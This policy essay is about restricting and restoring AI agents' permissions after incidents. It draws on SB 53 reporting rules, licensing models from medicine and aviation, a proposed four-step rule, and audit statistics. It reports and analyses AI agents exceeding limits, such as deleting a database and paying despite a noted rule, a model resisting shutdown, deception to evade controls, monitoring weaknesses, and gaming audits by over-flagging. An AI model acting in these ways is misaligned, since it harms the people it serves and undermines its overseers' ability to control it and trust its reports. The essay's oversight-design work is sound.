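The EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so for now its rules on general-purpose models matter more.

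SB 53's reporting duty covers only severe events. These include a catastrophic risk that materialises and a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee summarises a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The deletion of PocketOS's database falls far short of these thresholds. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so whether OpenAI had to report a similar attack would probably depend on the deception provision.

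The report can be short. The statutory text published by CounselStack requires it to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a plain description, and to say whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to give a cause or a remedy, whereas an FAA inspector has to record both even when only counseling a pilot.

Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. The public can't obtain them through records requests, and even the copies sent to the legislature and governor may have trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the office will publish anonymised summaries once a year (McGuireWoods, 2025). This secrecy reduces the damage that reporting does to a developer's reputation, and fear of that damage is probably the main reason developers keep quiet. However, a company running the same model may wait many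 months for a summary that doesn't name the model.

A developer that reports an incident gets confidentiality but no immunity. California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, can read the report and share it with other parts of government. Fines for not reporting are also small, capped at $1 million per violation. If a hidden incident had a one in ten chance of discovery, the fine would add at most $100,000 to the expected cost of hiding it, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue.

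SB 53 gives individuals more protection than it gives companies. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains that employees responsible for assessing or managing AI risks can raise safety concerns internally or with regulators without retaliation, and that large developers must provide an anonymous channel. The EU AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. Neither protection covers the developer's own incident report. California also lets members of the public report critical incidents, which partly follows the advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) to combine compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. But SB 53's threshold for a critical incident is so high that a user whose agent nearly deleted a database has nothing to report under the law.

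LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that outside evaluators also have no protection from retaliation, whether they make a report or take part in a government investigation. METR and Redwood could find the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring only because OpenAI gave them access, and a developer that disliked such findings could decline to invite its evaluators back.

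## A downgrade rule for AI agents, worked through

A developer that chooses its own evaluators and decides when its agents get their permissions back holds powers that medicine and aviation divide between several bodies. The professions divide these powers differently, and each arrangement has parts worth borrowing.

| | US state licensing boards | UK medical tribunals | US hospitals | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
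| Who decides | The board; in California a judge can suspend a doctor in the meantime | A tribunal, after the GMC refers the case | A department chair at first, then peers and the governing body | Inspectors for training; lawyers for suspension and revocation |
| Trigger | Usually a complaint | A complaint the GMC thinks it can prove | One incident, a trend or a reported concern | A violation, or doubt about competence |
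| Speed | Often years; sooner by interim order | Often years; sooner by interim order | The same day | Immediate in an emergency; otherwise usually after any appeal |
| Test | Did the conduct fall short of professional standards? | Is the doctor fit to practise now, and would the public keep its confidence? | Might waiting endanger a patient? For lasting limits, do the facts warrant them? | Was it intentional or reckless? Is the pilot willing, able and qualified? |
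| Appeal | Courts | Courts, for either side | A hearing before peers, then an appeal | NTSB, within about 60 days in an emergency |
| Route back | Probation, or a petition after some years | Review hearings; at least five years after erasure | Supervised cases | A re-examination, or a new certificate after a year |
| Protection of reports | Little: Vaught's admission counted against her | None in court for reflective notes | Most states keep peer review confidential | Strong for NASA and accepted airline reports; weak for answers to an inspector |

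Hospitals act fastest and can impose the narrowest restrictions, down to a single operation. The FAA is better at ending a restriction, because a pilot facing re-examination knows which test she has to pass. Outside aviation, people who report errors get little help. The companies that cut agents' permissions in 2026 could act as quickly as a hospital, but nobody could overrule most of them on appeal, and most published no test that an agent could pass to regain its permissions.

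### The rule

Nobody has adopted the following rule. It is a construction from the professional cases, and its deadlines are only suggestions.

1. Restrict. Anyone who works with the agent, or an automatic monitor, can immediately stop the kind of action that went wrong, in every copy, without finding anyone at fault. A second person reviews the restriction within two working days and can widen, narrow or lift it.
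2. Inquire. People who neither built the agent nor depend on its work look for the cause, using logs that the company preserves on the first day.
3. Repair. The company chooses a remedy that addresses the cause they found.
4. Restore. Before the agent's trial period starts, the company writes down what evidence will end the restriction. A named person signs when the evidence is in.

Suppose a company runs forty copies of an agent that reads suppliers' invoices, checks them against orders and pays them. The agent pays a £48,000 invoice twice. A clerk notices and stops all forty copies from sending payments without her approval. They still read invoices and draft payments, so the company keeps most of the benefit.

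Some payments may already be approved and waiting in a queue. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a way to catch these. Each approval records the version number of the agent's authority, which goes up whenever that authority changes. A checkpoint in front of the bank then rejects any payment with an old number. Shajari has tested this only in a trading system with a simulated broker, but the problem is real, since a restriction that doesn't cover queued payments could let a third payment through.

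The agent shouldn't try to recover the money itself, because if its record of events is wrong, it will plan the repair from that same record. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a coding agent that tried to create a folder, failed, and carried on as if it had succeeded. It then lost a user's files one by one by moving them into the folder that didn't exist.

Published proposals mostly agree that demotion should be quick. Under *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, any team member can demote an agent without formal approval, while promotion takes at least three to eight work cycles, depending on the tier. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for running computer networks, demotes an agent only in the category of incident where its failure rate has passed a threshold, much as a hospital might withdraw a doctor's permission to perform one procedure.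 *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for coding agents, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. Agents earn a level for one class of task and lose it automatically if their measured performance drops too far.

A failure threshold doesn't help when the first failure is disastrous, as PocketOS found. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) therefore distinguishes actions that people can reverse, such as committing code to a repository, from those they can't, such as sending commands to a chemical plant. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly reserves standing permissions for routine, reversible work. The invoice agent's largest payments should have required a person's approval from the start.

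The proposals give less detail about causes. An agent that loses a level whenever its failure rate passes a threshold has to regain it the same way whether the fault lay in its training or in a broken database. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) does better by separating three reasons why an agent's scores might fall: the professional it learned from has changed her methods, the agent has got worse, or the grading criteria have shifted. Only the second calls for rolling the agent back. The paper also makes demotion automatic but requires fresh evidence and a person's recorded authorisation to restore the level, which step 4 borrows. Weber and Taneja both work for a company. Their small pilot, in which one model graded another's answers, tested how to recover lost quality but not whether demotion works.

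A company can reasonably apply the rule to its own invoice agent, but when an agent treats patients, somebody outside the company should be able to apply it too. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* summarises a proposal by Eric Bressman and colleagues to license generative AI much as states license clinicians. A hospital could withdraw a system's local privileges, while a licensing board could put it on probation, require a patch, or suspend or revoke its licence. The board would also keep a public database of disciplined models, whereas patients can't look up a named doctor in the existing data bank.

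*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that wants faster deployment, gives a state official the final decision on suspension, with a board to advise. Two other provisions fit just culture well. The bill counts a material near miss as a reportable event, and it classifies a patient's condition by what the service could reasonably have known at the time, which protects the operator from being judged by a diagnosis that became obvious only later.

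Utah has already tried a simpler approach with an AI system that renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the state or the company end the arrangement at any time and for any reason. That makes withdrawal fast and easy, but it doesn't specify what the company would have to fix.

### Finding the cause without reading a mind

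Just culture sorts conduct by what the person knew and chose, and nobody can say with confidence what an AI agent knows in that sense. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) avoid this problem in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* by treating an agent's errors as "observable flaws" in its behaviour. They look for causes in the system, such as its training, and in the context, such as a misleading web page. They then ask whether the agent failed to pick up information, interpret it, choose well or carry out its choice.

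Inquirers can do something similar with the three just-culture categories by asking four questions that logs and re-runs can answer:

- Was the instruction present in the text the model received just before it acted? On a long task, the software may have cut or compressed earlier instructions.
- Did the risk appear in the agent's working, meaning the reasoning it wrote out before acting?
- Did it act against an explicit limit?
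- Would another model, given the same inputs and tools, do the same?

We can compare three versions of the double payment. In the first, the bank's feed is an hour late and shows the invoice as unpaid. The agent has the instruction never to pay twice, nothing in its reasoning suggests a duplicate, and other models also pay. This corresponds to human error, and the company should fix the feed.

Now suppose the check for earlier payments often times out. The agent notes in its reasoning that the check is slow and the invoice looks new, so it skips the check. Its instructions don't cover skipping. Some other models also skip the check, while others wait. This resembles at-risk behaviour, because the agent takes a shortcut without mentioning the danger in its reasoning. The payment system should refuse any payment without a completed check, and the company should find out whether it has been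 scoring the agent on speed.

In the worst version, the agent notes in its working both the earlier payment and the rule against a second one, then notes that the task can't close until a payment goes out, and pays. Other models stop and ask. Paying anyway is the nearest counterpart to reckless behaviour. Repeating the rule in stronger words probably wouldn't help, since the agent had already included it in its working. The limit has to be in the payment system, where the agent can't override it. The company also has reason to doubt every other limit that exists only as an instruction, so it should widen the restriction.

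So the categories can be applied to agents if they are used to pick a remedy. They no longer imply blame, which is most of what "reckless" means in ordinary speech, so recording the answers to the four questions would be clearer than recording the label alone.

The second question gives the least reliable answers. Ezell and colleagues warn that written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the action. If the reasoning mentions a risk, that risk was at least in the text the model was working from, but a risk it doesn't mention may still have influenced the action. Inquirers should also read the agent's reasoning on ordinary invoices, because if it writes "possible duplicate" about every one, the phrase is little evidence that it noticed a problem with the invoice in question.

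Re-runs are better evidence. The company could replay the incident 200 times with the original instructions and 200 times with a clearer version. If double payments fall from 60 to 1, the wording explains most of the problem. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports this pattern in a model that resisted being shut down. The resistance vanished once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority.

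Replays need the same model version, settings, tools and inputs, so step 2 preserves the logs on the first day. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default in 2025, and some business customers have agreements with AI companies under which nothing is stored.

Comparing models has the same weakness as Reason's substitution test, because models from different developers may have learned the same bad habit from similar data. An experienced payments clerk should therefore review the same inputs. Investigators can't rely on published results for this comparison. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* cites an index of 30 leading agents, of which 25 had disclosed no internal safety evaluations and 23 had no third-party testing.

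Once the inquiry has an answer, the remedy and the evidence for restoration follow from it.

| Finding | Remedy | Evidence for restoring the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Error: missing instruction, bad data or a faulty tool | Correct it | The agent passes replays of the incident and a short supervised trial |
| At-risk: a shortcut | Block the shortcut and stop rewarding it | A supervised trial in which the shortcut would still save time |
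| Reckless: the agent acted against a limit that its working mentioned | Enforce the limit outside the model; retrain or replace the model | A long supervised trial with hard cases, which outsiders judge |
| Too many errors, whatever their kind | Narrow the work, add checks or change the model | A failure rate below a ceiling set in advance |

The last row covers the nurse who keeps making honest slips. An agent can likewise make too many errors even if each has an innocent explanation, and the company can detect this only by counting the errors.

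### Why counting reports restricts the wrong agent

Suppose agents A and B each complete 1,000 tasks. A makes 10 errors and reports 90 per cent of them, while B makes 20 and reports 30 per cent. The company receives 9 reports about A and 6 about B. If it restricts whichever agent has more reports, it will restrict A, even though A makes half as many errors as B and leaves 1 unreported, compared with 14 for B.

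Several published proposals are open to this mistake because they rely on how often people correct or override an agent. A correction, like any other report, exists only if someone noticed the error and recorded it. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking.

The company can avoid the problem by auditing a random sample of all tasks, whether or not anyone reported an error. Reviewers check each task against the original records rather than the agent's account. If they check 200 of each agent's 1,000 tasks, they should find about 2 errors by A and 4 by B. This method no longer favours the agent that keeps quiet, but the sample is too small to trust, because about a quarter of the time it would include at least as many errors by A as by B purely by chance.

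A larger sample fixes this, and a company can often get one quickly because every copy of an agent runs on the same weights. Say it pools the work of ten copies, so that A has made 100 errors in 10,000 tasks and B has made 200. It audits 2,000 tasks from each:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 90 | 60 |
| Errors expected in the audit | 20 | 40 |
| Estimated error rate | 1% | 2% |
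| Audited errors the agent had reported | 18 | 12 |
| Estimated reporting rate | 90% | 30% |

Now the chance of A looking as bad as B is well under 1 per cent. The audit also gives each agent's reporting rate, which the company couldn't have worked out from the reports. Dividing each agent's reports by its rate gives the true totals, which are 100 errors for A (90 ÷ 0.9) and 200 for B (60 ÷ 0.3). B makes more errors and reports a smaller share of them, and these two faults need different remedies.

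This assumes that the reviewers catch every error in the sample. If they miss half of both agents' errors, the comparison still holds, but both measured error rates are too low. If B's errors are harder to spot than A's, the comparison will favor B. The company can measure how many errors the reviewers miss by planting known ones among the audited tasks. Weber and Taneja recommend similar checks.

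The Utah agreement includes a modest version of an audit. Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with excerpts from a random sample of its system's successes and failures. The audit would be stronger if the state drew the sample, because failures in the sample could hurt the company.

### How many clean tasks are enough?

Step 4 requires stated evidence, and a natural choice is a run of supervised tasks without a failure. If an agent fails with probability p on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible at the usual 95 per cent confidence level:

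n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean tasks, the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 clean tasks.

That is more than some real trials include. Healthesystems reports that physicians in Utah review Doctronic's renewals before the prescriptions go out for the first 250 patients, and after they go out for the next 1,000. Even if the first 250 were flawless, the failure rate could be as high as 1.2 per cent. Medical Economics (2026) says that the 250 applies to each class of drug, which would make it a much better test. If it covers all drugs together and, say, only 30 of the patients take blood thinners, the failure rate for that class could be almost 10 per cent even after a perfect record.

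In the trial's first five months, physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the system's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The reviewers were Doctronic's own, though the state has begun an independent review. Two doctors may reasonably disagree about a renewal, so the other 9 per cent weren't necessarily dangerous. But a company has to define failure before the trial, or it will be tempted to dismiss awkward cases afterwards as differences of opinion.

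The company also has to decide what happens after a failure. With one failure, it needs about 4,750 tasks to support the same claim of 1 in 1,000. Restarting the count after each failure is too lenient. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks on average has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, but if the company gives the same unchanged agent ten attempts, its chance of passing at least once is about 40 per cent.

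The formula gives too low a bound when tasks are alike. Suppose the 3,000 invoices come from 30 suppliers, with 100 from each, and the agent gets a supplier's layout either always right or always wrong. The company has then tested only 30 layouts, and the bound is about 10 per cent. Usually, results within a group are only partly correlated. Statisticians estimate the number of independent tasks as n / (1 + (m − 1)r), where m is the number of tasks in each group and r, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between results within a group. Even an r of 0.1 reduces these 3,000 invoices to the equivalent of about 275, which raises the bound to 1.1 per cent. The company can't estimate r from a clean run, which contains no failures to compare, so it has to use earlier errors or assume the worst.

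A trial also provides little evidence about situations it didn't include, so those need separate tests. For example, a trial on three thousand ordinary invoices doesn't show what the agent would do with a forged one, particularly if the forger keeps trying until something works.

Updates are a separate problem, because a clean record is weaker evidence about a changed model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that outside bodies issue certificates stating the most autonomy an agent may have. A change to the model, its tools or its surroundings could invalidate the certificate, though renewal would be quicker after minor changes. Shajari also doesn't presume that an agent keeps its authority after the agent changes.

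Applied strictly, this could keep an agent under supervision forever. If clerks can check 100 payments a day, checking 3,000 takes 30 working days, and by then the developer may have released another version. Replaying old invoices through the new version is much faster and should catch many new faults, though it can't test how the agent handles an unexpected email reply from a supplier.

Restoring the permission in stages also helps. After 300 clean payments, the company might let the agent pay invoices of up to £500 on its own, and after 3,000, invoices of up to £5,000. Even if the true failure rate is the highest consistent with the evidence, and each failure loses the whole payment, the company loses an average of at most £5 per payment at either stage. The agent is useful again within days, and a new version has to wait longer only for permission to make the larger payments.

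### What full withdrawal costs, and who might cheat

Shajari points out that agents don't face career or reputational penalties. Someone could conclude from this that a company doesn't need the careful procedure and should simply switch an agent off after any serious error.

This is right about punishment. A fixed suspension makes no sense for an agent, since the same weights would come back after 30 days with the same fault, so the rule has no sanctions. But withdrawal still has downsides for other people. The clerks would have to pay the invoices, and they make mistakes too. If they pay 3 in 1,000 invoices twice and the supervised agent pays 1 in 1,000 twice, switching the agent off triples the number of double payments. It also stops people from collecting evidence about whether the repair worked. Full withdrawal is the better choice when nobody knows how far the fault extends, as at OpenAI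 in July 2026, or when people can do the work as safely at little extra cost.

The clerks also have reasons to keep quiet about errors. If reporting a double payment means three weeks of doing the agent's work by hand, a clerk may prefer to ring the supplier and get the money back. Like the pilot, she would lose more by reporting the error than by risking discovery. She loses less under a narrow restriction that lets the agent keep drafting payments, because approving them takes less time than preparing them. The company can lend her office extra staff until the restriction ends, and shouldn't judge her manager on how much work the agent does. Random audits also give her less reason to hide the error, since they may find it anyway.

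If an agent is easy to stop, a team that dislikes it or prefers a rival product could stop it over trivial errors, much as competing doctors can misuse peer review. The second reviewer in step 1 is there partly to catch this. She should be able to lift a restriction within the two days without having to show that whoever imposed it acted in bad faith.

People may also be tempted to exploit leniency towards reported errors. A developer could, for example, train its agent to flag every task as possibly wrong. If B did this for all 1,000 of its tasks, it would report all 20 of its errors and achieve a perfect reporting rate, but only 2 per cent of its reports would be correct and people would stop reading them. The audit should therefore measure false reports as well as missing ones. Reported errors still count towards the audited failure rate, so an agent can't regain its permissions sooner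 by reporting them.

Staff are the ones who need protection when they report an agent's errors. An engineer who reports that an agent deleted a database may have to admit that she lent it her own credentials, against company policy. In aviation, she would often get no protection, because she knew she was breaking a rule. A company should protect her anyway, because shared credentials are one of the faults it most needs to hear about. It should withhold protection only if she saw a serious danger and ignored it, or falsified the logs afterwards.
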